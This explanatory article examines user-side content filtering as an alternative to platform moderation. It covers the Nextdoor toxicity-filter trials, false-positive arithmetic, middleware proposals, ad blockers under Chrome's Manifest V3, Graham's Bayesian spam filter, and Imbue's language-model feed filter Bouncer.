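# User-side content filtering: local filters and AI classifiers as an alternative to platform moderation

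## What user-side filtering is and what it can and cannot control

User-side filtering uses software to hide, reorder, blur or rewrite online content on a reader's behalf after a platform has sent it. It changes only what that reader sees. Ad blockers and email spam filters are familiar examples. Newer tools put a classifier, a program that assigns content to categories, between a person and a social media feed. In the strictest form, the classifier is an AI model running on the person's own phone or computer.

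The usual arrangement is platform moderation, in which the company that hosts a service removes, demotes or labels content under one set of rules for all its users. *Take the Power Back* (Luther, Heuer and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with community moderation, which covers one group or forum, and personal moderation, which affects a single user's view. The paper argues for personal moderation because meaning depends on context. A slur may be an attack or a word that a group has reclaimed, and the person reading it often knows which. Automated systems serving billions of people leave up abuse of marginalised groups and take down those groups' replies to it.

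### Three places for the decision

Instagram's word filter is a form of personal moderation, but Instagram built it and runs it. How many people a moderation decision affects is therefore a poor guide to who controls it. It is more useful to ask who wrote the rule, whose computer runs the classifier, and who can see the posts.

When filtering runs on a platform's server, the company controls the whole process, though other companies may supply parts of it. In *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, Grüning and Katsaros (2026) describe a trial that began in 2023 on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours. Nextdoor used Perspective API, a free toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, to score new English-language posts and comments. It hid those that scored 0.70 or more from the newsfeeds of a test group. Members chose neither the threshold, which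 Nextdoor set, nor the model, which Google supplied.

Another option is middleware, third-party software that filters or ranks content on the user's behalf, on a server or on the device. Gobo, an experiment that MIT's Center for Civic Media started in 2017, combined a user's accounts on several platforms into one feed and offered dials for turning "seriousness" up or "rudeness" down. Users set the dials, but someone else decided what counted as rude. *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression* (2025) objects to middleware in general because the provider defines the categories and thresholds, and the user picks from presets.

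A reader can in principle write the filtering rule and run the model on their own phone or computer (on-device inference), so that no new company receives the posts. But a browser extension, an add-on that reads and changes web pages as the user views them, may run on a laptop and still send every post to an AI company's server for classification (hosted inference). Isaac Brickman, in the Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure's *A Taxonomy of Middleware* (2025), separates client-side tools, which only rewrite what the user sees, from server-side tools, which exchange data with the platform's own servers, normally through an API, the platform's official channel for outside software. This distinction describes how a tool reaches the content, so an extension that sends posts elsewhere for classification can be client-side in Brickman's sense and offer no more privacy than a remote service.

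| Where the filter works | Who writes the rule | Who runs the classifier | Who sees the posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform's server | The platform | The platform or its supplier | The platform and any supplier |
| Third-party server | The service, with some settings for the reader | The service | The platform and the service |
| Device, hosted inference | The reader or the tool's maker | The tool's maker or an AI company | The platform and whoever runs the model |
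| Device, on-device inference | The reader or the tool's maker | The reader's own hardware | The platform, and nobody new |

Whoever runs a classifier can shut it down. Google will end service for the Perspective API, the classifier that Nextdoor used, after December 31, 2026, and will not directly help users move to a replacement, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* page. Platforms and volunteers whose filters depend on the API's scores will have to find another source. A model stored on a user's laptop can't be shut down this way, but it will become outdated.

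### What a filter can change, and what it cannot reach

Hiding a post is the bluntest option. A filter can also cover the post with a warning, blur an image, move the item down the feed (reranking), or rewrite it in milder words. In a three-round survey, Luther and colleagues asked 40 activists in Germany who had experienced hate speech about features that included a choice of response: remove the post, blur it, hide it behind a warning, or move it to a folder for later review. Earlier research had found that fear of missing something puts people off such tools. The activists wanted to be able to oversee and reverse filtering on every part of Instagram that the survey covered.

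None of these actions affects what other people see. This hardly matters for spam or tedious arguments, but it matters a great deal for harassment. If someone publishes a woman's home address, a filter that hides the post from her doesn't stop strangers from reading it. In *Shaping the Future of Social Media with Middleware*, a report that grew out of a symposium of researchers, technologists and activists, Hogg, DiResta and colleagues (2024) concede that hiding harmful content from its target does little to reduce the harm while others can still see it.

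There is also little evidence that filtering offensive content from users' feeds makes them behave better. Grüning and Katsaros report two randomised trials on Nextdoor, each with 100,000 members. Nextdoor ran the filter, but the treatment resembled user-side filtering because it changed only what the test group saw. In the 2022 trial, a comment could be hidden only after another member had reported it, by which time many people had read it, and views of offensive comments fell by just 12%. The later trial scored content almost as soon as members posted it and cut views of offensive posts by 95%. Members did not visit the site more, post more, or write fewer offensive things in either trial, although the samples were large enough to detect effects of 0.02 standard deviations. Grüning and Katsaros also cite earlier work on Facebook, where removing a comment and notifying its author made that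 author less likely to post similar comments, while quietly filtering comments from view had no significant effect, so deterrence, to the extent that it exists, seems to require the platform to remove content.

A user-side filter also cannot restore a post that the platform has deleted, because the post never reaches the user's device. Engler, in *Middleware and the Customization of Content Moderation*, expects platform-wide policies to remain necessary for material such as terrorist propaganda, with middleware applied on top of them. A filter alone therefore does not help someone who thinks platforms remove too much. The platform would first have to decide to remove less and leave the rest to filters.

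The remaining limit is that a user-side filter cannot show posts the platform never sends. The feed is a small selection from the platform's inventory, the full set of posts it could show a user. Hogg and colleagues estimate that perhaps 500 million items are posted on X each day. A filter in the browser receives only the few dozen or few hundred that X's ranking system has picked. It can remove the worst of them and reorder the rest, but it cannot promote a friend's announcement that the ranking system left out. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) observes that most tools for controlling feeds work this way, by restricting what the platform normally serves.

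Filtering a batch of posts that has already arrived is much easier than replacing a platform's ranking system, and a laptop can do it. A replacement would have to take in and index a huge volume of posts and respond within a fraction of a second, which Hogg and colleagues consider well beyond the means of a small company working alone. Their report describes filtering as perhaps the easiest form of middleware to build, and academic researchers already use it to test alternative feeds without asking the platforms.

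### Thresholds, errors and rare posts

Most classifiers return a score rather than a yes or no. *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a page from Google's machine-learning course, gives the example of a spam detector that assigns each email a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the email is spam. Someone then has to choose a threshold, the score above which the program treats an email as spam. Raising the threshold sends fewer legitimate emails to the spam folder (false positives) but lets more spam into the inbox (false negatives), and lowering it does the reverse.

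The toxicity threshold can vary even within one project. Nextdoor hid content at a score of 0.70, while the researchers counted a member's own post as offensive starting at 0.60.

When unwanted posts are rare, a filter with low error rates can still hide more acceptable posts than unwanted ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a feed delivers 1,000 posts, 20 of which the reader does not want. A filter that catches 90% of the unwanted posts and wrongly flags 5% of the other 980 would hide 18 unwanted posts and 49 acceptable ones. Acceptable posts would make up about 73% of what it hid.

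Now cut the false positive rate, the share of acceptable posts that the filter wrongly flags, from 5% to 0.1% and leave everything else alone. The filter still hides 18 unwanted posts, along with about one acceptable one, and roughly 95% of what it hides was unwanted. In general, if *b* is the share of posts that are unwanted, *c* the share of those that the filter catches, and *f* the false positive rate, then the share of hidden posts that deserved it is

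*bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

When *b* is small, the result depends mostly on *f*. For even half of the hidden posts in this example to be unwanted, *f* would have to fall to about 1.8%. A stricter threshold lowers both *f* and *c*, so lowering *f* alone usually requires a better classifier.

How much of a feed people would rather not see depends on the person and the rule. For outright abuse, the guess of 2% may be too high. In the weeks before the 2022 Nextdoor trial, members of the control group each viewed about 330 comments on average, and someone had reported about 2.3 of these (0.7%) as hurtful or harmful, though reports surely miss some. At that rate, about one in nine of the comments flagged by the filter with the 5% error would be abusive.

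Readers may never notice the posts their filter hides by mistake. In the illustrative case, unwanted posts fall from 20 in 1,000 to 2 in 933, so the feed looks much cleaner, but readers can't see the 49 wanted posts that were also removed. In the 2022 trial, Nextdoor gave members a switch for showing filtered comments again, and they used it in under 1% of the times it appeared. This is a good argument for warnings and blurs over silent removal, at least until people have some idea of how often their filter is wrong.

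User-side filtering changes who is affected by a mistake. A personal filter's false positive hides a post from one reader, who can loosen the rule, while a platform's false positive can remove the post for everyone.

### From protocols to middleware

The current debate owes much to *Protocols, Not Platforms*, an essay by the technology writer Mike Masnick that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in August 2019. Masnick wanted social media to work like email. Because email runs on open standards, a person can read a Gmail account in Apple's software, add another company's filtering service, or leave Google and still write to the same people. Social media would likewise run on shared protocols, with many competing interfaces and filters on top. Masnick argues that central moderation will always produce false positives and false negatives, partly because people disagree about which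 is which, so the decisions should move to "the ends of the network". Few people would want to write all their own rules, but they could subscribe to a filter from a civil liberties group or a political party and then adjust it. Masnick also acknowledged that such a system could prove too complicated for people who just want it to work.

In December 2019, months after the essay appeared, Jack Dorsey, then chief executive of Twitter, announced a team named Bluesky to explore rebuilding Twitter as an open protocol. He cited the essay in the announcement, as Masnick (2019) recounted in the magazine *Reason*. Bluesky later became an independent network, on which outside services label posts for the users who subscribe to them.

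A Stanford working group under the political scientist Francis Fukuyama made a similar proposal that kept the big platforms. Its 2020 white paper proposed an "editorial layer" of competing companies between the platforms and their users. Fukuyama (2021), in *Making the Internet Safe for Democracy*, judged four other remedies inadequate: breaking the companies up, regulating content, letting users carry their data elsewhere, and privacy law. His chief concern was the power of a few firms to sway an election, while Masnick's was speech. Critics objected that some middleware would deliberately spread falsehoods, and Fukuyama largely accepted this. According to Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021), the aim was to reduce the platforms' power over political debate, and Fukuyama did not trust anyone with the power to remove falsehoods from it.

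Daphne Keller, a Stanford legal scholar and former Google lawyer, liked the idea of middleware but doubted that anyone was ready to build it. *The Future of Platform Power* (Keller, 2021) set out four questions about middleware that would need answers.

1. **Is it technically feasible?** Outsiders would have to process enormous quantities of platform data remotely, and do it about as well as the platform does.
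2. **Who gets paid?** Without a profit motive, Keller expected no middleware, or too little of it. Fukuyama suggested that governments might have to make platforms share advertising revenue.
3. **Who bears the cost of curation?** Facebook employs tens of thousands of moderators in dozens of languages, and no small provider can match that.
4. **What happens to friends' data?** A user can hand over their own posts. Keller's example of the harder case is a cousin who shares breastfeeding photographs with a short list of friends and never agreed that a start-up could look at them.

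An earlier curation scheme had failed for lack of curators. In the early 2000s, the Internet Content Rating Association planned to let people choose trusted third parties whose lists would block or permit websites in their browsers. None came forward, because the work was hard and thankless and the scheme gave them no way to earn money. Keller considered a shared database of background facts, so that twenty providers would not each have to pay to translate the same Brazilian song, but feared that it would also spread the large platforms' judgments.

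Giving middleware access to friends' data makes it more useful but reduces those friends' privacy. Fukuyama proposed that middleware should have no access to friends' private posts. By Keller's estimate, a provider on Facebook might then miss content from more than 80% of users, and would struggle to compete with a company that has access to everything.

Hogg and colleagues returned to these problems in 2024 and proposed engineering solutions to some of them. A few large indexing services could do the heavy processing for many small feed providers, as happens on Bluesky. Alternatively, providers could run their code on the platform's own servers, so that no user data left the platform. They acknowledge that platforms would be unlikely to pay for this without a share of the revenue or a law requiring it. *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (2026) reports that few platforms have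 yet opened their core services significantly to outsiders, and that it is unclear whether third-party feeds can compete with the platforms' own.

Running the filter on the reader's device makes two of Keller's questions much easier, because the device handles only posts that have already arrived and the cousin's photographs stay on a phone that was already allowed to display them. Payment remains unsolved. A general-purpose language model already contains much of the knowledge of slang, songs and political symbols that Keller wanted in a common database, so the company that trained the model has already paid for that part of curation. But if millions of personal filters rely on the same few models, they may also share those models' blind spots, which is close to the uniformity Keller feared from the database.

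## Ad blockers and spam filters: two older forms of user-side filtering

People were filtering their own browsing and email long before anyone proposed middleware for social media. Speakers at a Knight First Amendment Institute event in April 2026 named ad blockers as an early example of middleware, as Tyler reported in *A Conversation on Middleware and User Control* (2026). Ad blocking still happens mostly in the user's browser, under rules the user can inspect and change. Spam filtering seemed to be developing the same way in the early 2000s, but email companies took it over and now run it mostly on their servers.

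### How an ad blocker works

When someone opens a news page, the browser fetches the article, whose code then triggers dozens of requests for pictures, fonts, advertisements and tracking scripts, many of them to other companies' servers. An ad blocker, usually a browser extension, checks each request against a list of rules and cancels those that match, so the advertisements don't download and the tracking companies don't receive the requests.

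Some ads get past this, for instance because they come from the same server as the article. The blocker uses element hiding for these. The browser still downloads the ad, but the blocker adds a style instruction that stops the browser from displaying it.

Most blockers draw their rules from shared filter lists. The best known is EasyList, which a small group of volunteers maintains with suggestions from the public. A typical blocking rule looks like this:

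`||ads.example.com^`

In words: "Cancel any request to ads.example.com or to any of its subdomains." The two bars take in the subdomains, as theluckystrike's *Chrome Extension Declarative Net Request*, a programming guide, explains. The caret marks where the name has to end, so the rule does not catch ads.example.community. An element-hiding rule has a different form:

`news.example.com##.sponsored`

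This rule hides everything on news.example.com that is labelled "sponsored" in its code. More than 40% of EasyList's rules hide content in this way, according to Google's *Content filtering*, a guide for extension developers.

An ad blocker of this sort checks whether an address matches a rule, so it computes no score and needs no threshold. It makes mistakes when a rule is too broad or out of date. *Agentic AI* (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2026), which compares four technologies promoted as acting for their users, cites research showing that about 90% of EasyList's blocking rules go unused in ordinary browsing and that false positives can last for weeks or months. But anyone can read the list, argue with its maintainers, or copy it and run a rival version. Users can also add rules or switch the blocker off for one site.

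There is no precise count of people who use these tools. *Privacy vs. Profit* (2025), a study from Goethe University Frankfurt, cites another source's figure of about 31.5% of internet users worldwide. Gamba and colleagues cite an estimate of roughly 100 million users for Adblock Plus alone in the late 2010s.

### Google's new rules for extensions

An extension can do only what the browser permits. Chrome's older extension system, Manifest V2, included an interface named webRequest. With this interface, Chrome paused each request and passed it to the extension, whose own code could cancel it based on any logic the developer chose.

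Google announced a replacement, Manifest V3, in November 2018. An ordinary extension now gives Chrome a set of rules in advance, through an interface called declarativeNetRequest, and Chrome checks requests against them. The extension can still observe requests and add rules to block similar ones in future, but it can no longer pause a request while its own code examines it. Extensions that an employer or school installs by policy can still do this.

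Google's stated reasons were security, privacy and speed. The old interface let extensions see their users' traffic, and some extensions were found to steal data or inject ads. With the new one, a blocker can stop requests "without intercepting them and viewing their content", according to Google's *chrome.declarativeNetRequest* page. This improves privacy, since a dishonest ad blocker could learn a great deal about its user. The case on speed is weaker. *Privacy vs. Profit* cites an earlier test in which Manifest V2 blockers did not significantly slow the browser. Critics also point to Google's advertising revenue, which The Next Web's *Google is about to disable uBlock Origin* puts at an estimated $239.5 billion for 2025.

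Much of the argument has been about how many rules an extension may have. Chrome guarantees each extension 30,000 rules in its installation package and lets all extensions share a pool of 300,000 more, so a blocker that has the pool to itself can have up to 330,000. EasyList has around 35,000 network rules. While running, a blocker can also add up to 30,000 rules that Google considers safe, such as simple blocking rules. The cap is 5,000 for riskier rules, such as those that redirect a request.

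The cap used to be 5,000 for all rules added this way. AdGuard, an ad blocker maker, told Google that volunteers and companies made more than 2,600 changes to popular lists each week. About 5% of its users had custom lists, and a quarter of those users exceeded the cap. Google then raised it, according to Google's *Improving content filtering in Manifest V3*. A blocker can therefore adapt without sending an update through Google's store review, contrary to The Next Web's claim, at least when the new rules fit the permitted format. But blockers have permanently lost the ability to run their own logic on a request before it goes out.

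uBlock Origin, a free blocker by the developer Raymond Hill, relied on that freedom. Google's *Manifest V2 support timeline* records how the company withdrew it:

- In January 2022 the Chrome Web Store stopped accepting new public extensions of the old type.
- In October 2024 Google began disabling the ones that people had already installed.
- In July 2025 it disabled them for all users of Chrome 138.
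- On August 31, 2026 it removed the last of them from the store.

Some users kept uBlock Origin running in Chrome through hidden settings. Google removed these too, in versions 150 and 151 of Chromium, the code Chrome is built on, according to reports that Tsai collected in *Dropping Manifest V2 Extensions* (2026). Version 1.74 of uBlock Origin was the last stable release for Chrome, as Keverenge reported in *Chrome's ad-blocking champion gets one last update before the curtain falls* (2026). Hill offers Chrome users a less capable replacement, uBlock Origin Lite. Firefox still runs the full version. Other Chromium-based browsers can continue to support the old type of extension, but the removal affected their users as well because they often install extensions from Google's store, as CyberInsider pointed out. Brave, one of these browsers, now hosts uBlock Origin itself.

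The measured loss in ad blocking is small. *Privacy vs. Profit* compared the old and new versions of four blockers (Adblock Plus, AdGuard, Stands and uBlock Origin) on 114 websites in ten rounds. It then repeated the test on two further samples of nearly 200 sites each. The new versions showed no statistically significant drop in ads or trackers blocked, and the new version of Stands blocked about six more trackers than the old one. Pages looked slightly worse with the new versions because more empty boxes remained where ads had been.

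Gamba and colleagues nevertheless describe the change as a substantial reduction in what blockers can do. They may still be right, because the Frankfurt test covered only the web as it was in early 2025, after the makers of blockers had spent years redesigning them and Google had loosened its limits. The test can't show how well blockers will cope if advertisers adopt methods that a fixed rule format does not cover. The makers will then have to ask Google for a change, and users who dislike the answer will have to switch browsers.

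Manifest V3 affects filters for social media feeds less than it affects ad blockers. It still lets extensions alter a page after it has loaded and update their lists of things to hide from a server. Feed filters in the browser, including those that use a language model, such as Bouncer, depend on being able to alter the loaded page and have little need to cancel network requests.

### Websites, paid exceptions and the courts

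Some websites try to detect ad blockers by placing a decoy on the page that looks like an ad and checking whether it disappears, or by looking for missing advertising code. Studies from 2016 and 2020 that Gamba and colleagues cite found such detectors on about 6–7% of high-traffic sites. List maintainers responded with rules that disable the detectors, and the two sides have continued to counter each other since. In field experiments at *Forbes*, shutting out readers who used blockers reduced their engagement, especially among those who visited less often, while a softer request to allow the site's ads kept more readers and gradually persuaded some to agree.

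A blocker's own maker may weaken it too. In 2011 Eyeo, the German company behind Adblock Plus, introduced Acceptable Ads, a program that lets through ads meeting its criteria for size, placement and labelling unless the user turns it off. Most publishers joined for free, but those who showed more than about 10 million acceptable ads a month paid a standard rate of 30% of the revenue, according to Fortune (2016). The classification still happened in the reader's browser, but Eyeo wrote the default rule and took money from some of the companies whose ads it let through, whereas uBlock Origin has no such program.

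In 2017, the Coalition for Better Ads, an industry body that Google co-founded, published a list of unacceptable ad formats. By 2019, Chrome was filtering ads in those formats for all its users. Gamba and colleagues note that neither filter-list volunteers nor consumer groups were formally represented in the coalition.

Axel Springer, the German publisher of *Bild* and *Die Welt*, has spent years trying to stop Adblock Plus in court. Its first attempt relied on competition law. In June 2016 a court held that ad blocking was legal but that Eyeo could not charge Springer for an exception. The attempt finally failed in 2018, according to heise online's *Copyright*. FSFE (2025), a free-software group, says Springer lost because internet users alone decide whether to use Adblock Plus and because it does not directly interfere with Springer's business.

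Springer then turned to copyright. Before displaying a page, a browser builds a model of it in the computer's memory, a tree of headings, paragraphs and boxes known as the document object model, along with a similar structure for styles. Element hiding changes what the browser produces from these structures. According to nrfdigitalteam's *German Federal Court refers ad blocker case back to Hamburg* (2025), a law-firm note, the dispute depends on whether copyright protects the structures as part of a computer program. If it does, a blocker that alters them may need the publisher's permission.

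Two Hamburg courts rejected Springer's copyright claim over Adblock Plus, in 2022 and 2023. In the latest known ruling, on July 31, 2025, Germany's Federal Court of Justice overturned the second decision and sent the case back to the Hamburg Higher Regional Court for a new hearing. The federal court held that an ad blocker could infringe Springer's exclusive right to modify its programs, but did not decide whether Adblock Plus does.

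The copyright case matters to more people than the competition case, which was about one company's business. A right over the structure of a page could reach any extension that rewrites pages, including free ones and those that hide social media posts. eyeo's *German court decision* warns that people who enlarge a website's text or control what their children see would also infringe copyright. Eyeo has an interest in making Springer's claim sound absurd, but the worry is reasonable because Springer's theory doesn't depend on the hidden item being an advertisement.

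### A spam filter that learns from its owner

Early spam filters used handwritten rules. Paul Graham, a programmer, found that looking for the word "click" caught 79.7% of the spam in his collection and wrongly flagged 1.2% of his legitimate mail. After six months of adding rules, he still couldn't catch the last few percent of spam, and stricter filters flagged more legitimate messages. *A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002) proposed a filter that learns from the user's own mail. Two papers from 1998 had already described the idea, as Graham acknowledged in *Better Bayesian Filtering* (2003), but his essay made it popular.

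The user sorts mail into two piles, spam and legitimate, mostly by pressing one of two delete buttons. Graham had about 4,000 messages in each. For every word, the program compares how often it occurs in the two piles. Suppose a word appears 400 times in 4,000 spam messages and 10 times in 4,000 legitimate ones. Graham doubled the legitimate count to make false positives less likely, so the 10 becomes 20 and the rates are 0.1 and 0.005 per message. The word's spam probability is then 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.005), or about 0.95.

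When a new message arrives, the program picks the fifteen words whose probabilities lie furthest from 0.5 and combines them using Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence. For two words with probabilities *p* and *q*, the result is

*pq* / (*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)).

In Graham's mail, a message containing "sex" had a 0.97 probability of being spam, and one containing "sexy" had a 0.99 probability. With no other evidence, a message containing both has a spam probability of 0.9603 / (0.9603 + 0.0003), or 99.97%. Graham treated anything above 90% as spam but noted that the exact threshold mattered little, because few messages scored in the middle of the range.

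Innocent words lower the probability that a message is spam. If a friend's message contains "sex" along with two words that each have a spam probability of 0.05, the same formula gives about an 8% chance that the message is spam, and it goes to the inbox. The formula treats words as independent evidence, which they are not, and assumes that spam and legitimate mail are equally likely to begin with.

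By Graham's count, the filter missed fewer than 5 in 1,000 spam messages and flagged no legitimate ones. That is one programmer's result on his own mail, but others reported similar accuracy. Coding Horror's *Some Plan(s) for Spam* reports that POPFile, a filter of this kind, reached 95% accuracy within a day of being installed and nearly 99% after two months.

Graham thought each person should have their own word probabilities. "Lisp", the name of a programming language, appeared often in his legitimate mail and never in spam, so it worked almost like a password. Personal filters would let people define spam for themselves, and spammers would struggle to write one message that got past them all. One spam did reach Graham's inbox because it mentioned Perl, Python and the name of his friend Morris, but other people's filters would probably have caught it. *Spam Filtering's Last Stand*, an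 early reply, argued that personalisation was much less powerful than people supposed.

Graham's spam filter was part of a web-based mail reader, so a personal filter did not have to run on the user's own computer. When mail companies took over spam filtering, they could in principle have kept a separate filter for each customer.

### Why spam filtering moved and ad blocking stayed

Mail servers had filtered some spam from the start. In the 1990s volunteers ran public blocklists of abusive senders' addresses, and any server operator could subscribe. From the mid-2000s, spammers sent their mail through large networks of hijacked home computers and kept varying the text. Blocklists worked poorly against this, as did filters trained on only one person's mail.

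A large provider has a great advantage in filtering spam because it may see thousands of copies of a new scam within minutes, while one person may receive only one. Once enough customers mark the message as spam, the provider can filter it for everyone else. It can also check whether a server is authorized to send mail for the domain it names, and keep a record of that server's past behaviour. Gamba and colleagues report that this advantage grew as the big providers accumulated more data. Provider filters were also more convenient, since they were already running when someone opened an account and didn't need to be installed or trained on mail the user had sorted.

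Graham's delete-as-spam button survived this change, but a click that once trained only the user's own filter now also counts as a vote in a shared one. The shared filter can misclassify a user's mail in ways that the user can't easily correct.

Spam filtering has worked well for recipients but less well for senders. Gamba and colleagues say that spam reaches inboxes at the main providers far less often than in the mid-2000s. But the providers do not explain why they reject a message, and small and independent senders often struggle to get through. The main industry forum on spam restricts its membership and keeps its proceedings private. Gamba and colleagues argue that people lost the organised means to challenge spam rules just as the filters improved, though they admit that they can't tell from their cases whether the improvement required the loss.

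| | Ad blocker | Graham's spam filter | Mail provider's filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the rule | List volunteers, the blocker's maker and the reader | The reader, by sorting mail | The provider, with help from users' reports |
| Where classification happens | The reader's browser | The reader's mail service or computer | The provider's servers |
| What the filter learns from | Public web addresses and page code | One person's mail | Mail and reports from many customers |
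| Who can weaken it | Browser makers, websites, blocker companies and courts | Spammers who imitate the reader's usual mail | The provider, or spammers who adapt |

Ad blocking stayed on the user's side because the evidence it needs is public. An advertising server usually has the same address for everyone who visits a page, so a volunteer who sees an ad can write a rule that works for millions of other people, without anyone handing over private data. Spam filtering improves with access to large amounts of private mail, which only the providers have.

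Financial incentives matter at least as much. Spam takes up a mail provider's storage and annoys its customers, so the provider wants roughly what its users want. A website funded by advertising has no such reason to remove its own ads. Only browser makers could easily take over ad blocking, and how much they block depends on how they make money. Brave builds the community filter lists into its browser. Google, which sells more advertising than any other company covered by the coalition's standards, has Chrome block only the formats that those standards rule out.

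### Could platforms treat abuse like spam?

Consumer Reports' *Treating Online Abuse Like Spam*, published with the writers' group PEN America in 2025, proposes extending the spam folder to harassment. The idea goes back to the journalist Sarah Jeong's book *The Internet of Garbage*. A filter would scan comments, mentions and direct messages, and move likely abuse into a separate dashboard. The target could review it, ask a trusted friend to do so, report it, or leave it unread. Other people would still see the posts. Users would set the filter's strictness, but the platform would normally run the classifier, or else open its systems so that another company could. In this respect the plan resembles the modern spam filter more than the ad blocker.

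Parts of the system already exist. The live-streaming site Twitch gives streamers a filter with four levels of strictness. Twitch told the researchers that 80% of channels used this or a related tool, up from 20% in 2022. But the filter holds messages back from a public chat, so it affects everyone there. Two outside tools came closer to a personal filter. Block Party moved suspect Twitter mentions into a folder for later review, and TRFilter helped journalists document and mute abuse. Both stopped working as designed after X changed the terms and price of access to its data.

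The comparison with spam has several weaknesses, most of which Consumer Reports acknowledges. Filters can identify spammers by their volume and sending addresses, but abusive people mostly post ordinary things. In a study of Reddit that the report cites, only 2.9% of comments from accounts that engaged in abuse were toxic. The sender's record is therefore much less useful for predicting whether the next message will be abusive, and the filter has to rely on the content, which is harder to judge. For example, trolls have sent women journalists pictures of empty egg cartons to taunt them about their fertility, and a shared classifier could easily mistake these for ordinary pictures of groceries.

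People also disagree about what abuse is. In another study the report cites, participants disagreed on the toxicity of 85% of the comments. Graham's argument that people should define spam for themselves therefore applies even more strongly to insults. But training a personal filter his way would be unpleasant, because someone would have to read and sort a lot of abuse, which the target wants to avoid. A friend could do the sorting, or a language model could filter from a written description instead of examples.

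Abuse can also be much rarer than spam, which makes false positives a larger share of what a filter hides. Graham's crude "click" rule caught 79.7% of spam and wrongly flagged 1.2% of other mail. If half of all incoming mail is spam, about 98.5% of what the rule hides is spam. In the weeks before the 2022 trial, Nextdoor members reported 0.7% of comments. If that were the share of comments that are abusive, only about a third of what an abuse filter with the same error rates hid would be abuse. If half of the replies to a journalist were abusive, the share would rise to about 98.5% again. The spam comparison therefore works best for people under heavy attack, who also need the filter most. A sensible design would let them tighten it during an attack and loosen it afterwards.

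Moving a message to a folder also helps less when the message is abusive. Yoel Roth, formerly Twitter's head of trust and safety, distinguishes harm that depends on the target seeing the content from harm that does not. A scam is harmless in a folder the target never opens, and an insult mostly is too. But publishing someone's home address is harmful even if they never see the post, and the target may need to know about a credible threat. Having a friend check the folder is safer than leaving it unopened, but Consumer Reports rightly insists that platforms must keep moderating as well.

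Mail companies built good spam filters because spam cost them money, but social media platforms may not have the same motive to filter abuse. Several people whom Consumer Reports interviewed think abuse can look like engagement to a platform, and engagement brings in advertising. Roth disagrees, saying that advertisers have pushed platforms to do more, and the report notes that X lost 59% of its advertising revenue after it cut its moderation staff. Still, according to the report, the technology exists and the idea has been around for years, yet no major platform has built the full system. If platforms have little reason to build an abuse filter, its supporters may have to put one in the reader's browser, as the makers of ad blockers did with theirs. They would need a classifier that reads the posts, because harassment, unlike advertising, seldom comes from an address that volunteers can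 list.

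## Bouncer: filtering a social media feed with a language model on the phone or in the browser

In April 2026 Imbue, an AI company in San Francisco, released Bouncer, a filter for X. Users type what they don't want to see in ordinary words, such as "crypto", "rage politics" or "arrogance", and a language model checks each post against the list. According to Imbue's announcement, *Bouncer* (2026), Millan Philipose developed the filter because X had led to real friendships and good information about local elections, but also kept showing Philipose posts that caused anger and dejection. By November 2026 the Chrome version had about 10,000 users.

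### The path of one post

Suppose a user has listed "crypto", and X sends a post in which someone boasts of turning $200 into $9,000 with a new coin. The word "crypto" does not appear in it. According to the code repository for Imbue's *Bouncer*, the extension handles the post as follows:

1. It detects that the page has changed. X adds posts as the user scrolls, and a standard browser feature, the MutationObserver, runs Bouncer's code each time.
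2. It copies the post's text, images and other details from the page, using a component written for X's layout.
3. It puts the post in a queue and sends it to a language model along with the user's topics.
4. The model returns the topic that the post matches, if any, and a reason.
5. If there is a match, the post fades from the page and joins a list of filtered posts.
6. Bouncer stores the result, so that the same post does not need another check if it reappears.

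The user can open the list of hidden posts, read each one next to the reason for hiding it, and restore it with a click. If the filter misses a post, the user can click a trash-can icon to see three suggested reasons why the post might be annoying. Choosing one adds a filter for similar posts.

Bouncer reads posts from the page that X has already delivered, so it does not need X's official API or a paid account with API access, but Imbue must update the extension whenever X changes its page layout. There are also small faults in how the extension works with X's site. One Firefox user complained in *Reviews for Bouncer* that when they opened a post and went back, the filter took a while to reapply and they ended up at a different place in the timeline.

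X has its own word filter, which works well enough for a fixed vocabulary. But muting "Trump" also hides a post about a trump card, and it misses an angry post that refers to the president only as "he". A language model can use the rest of the sentence to work out what "trump" or "he" refers to. However, Imbue conceded that figurative language "trips it up" when the company presented Bouncer on the forum Hacker News in *Control your X/Twitter feed using a small on-device LLM* (kanjun, 2026). Imbue's announcement gives no error rates for topic filtering, which is why most people install Bouncer.

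Users can't set a threshold either. The model returns either a topic or no match, so users who find the filter too strict have to reword the topic or restore posts one at a time. The model's reasons help with this, although a language model can produce a plausible reason that had little to do with its answer.

Filtering by tone, unlike filtering by subject, can skew the balance of opinion in a feed. Suppose that 30% of the posts about a new law calmly support it, 10% calmly oppose it and 60% oppose it furiously. After a flawless "rage politics" filter, three-quarters of the remaining posts about the law would support it. Users could discover the imbalance by reading the list of hidden posts, but people who installed a filter to avoid angry posts are unlikely to do so.

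### Where the model runs

Bouncer's default model at launch was Qwen 3.5 4B, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The April version of Imbue's *Bouncer* (2026) states that Imbue ran the model in its own data centre. The title of the Hacker News post included the phrase "a small on-device LLM", but according to the text of the post, the model ran on Imbue's servers, with an experimental option to run it locally.

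By default, Bouncer sent a new user's feed to Imbue, but some coverage wrongly described the filtering as local. *Bouncer Filters Your Twitter Feed Using a Tiny AI Model* said that "nothing leaves your phone or browser". Martinez, in *Imbue's Bouncer*, wrote that the tool processed feeds locally and avoided the cloud.

The hosted model is still the default in the browser. By September 2026 Imbue had replaced Qwen with Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a much larger open-weight model from Google. According to the Chrome Web Store listing for Imbue's *Bouncer*, updated that November, people can choose a separate mode that runs the model on the laptop "for maximum privacy".

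| Version or feature | Model | Where classification happens | Who sees the posts, besides X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser, default | Gemma 4 26B-A4B | Imbue's data centre | Imbue |
| Browser, on-device mode | Gemma 4 E2B; the code repository also lists Qwen models with 4 billion parameters | The user's computer | Nobody new |
| Browser, with the user's own account at an AI company | For example Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5 Nano | That company's servers | That company |
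| iPhone, on-device filtering | Gemma 4 E2B | The phone | Nobody new |
| Detection of AI-generated images | A 7-billion-parameter image model | Imbue's servers | Imbue |

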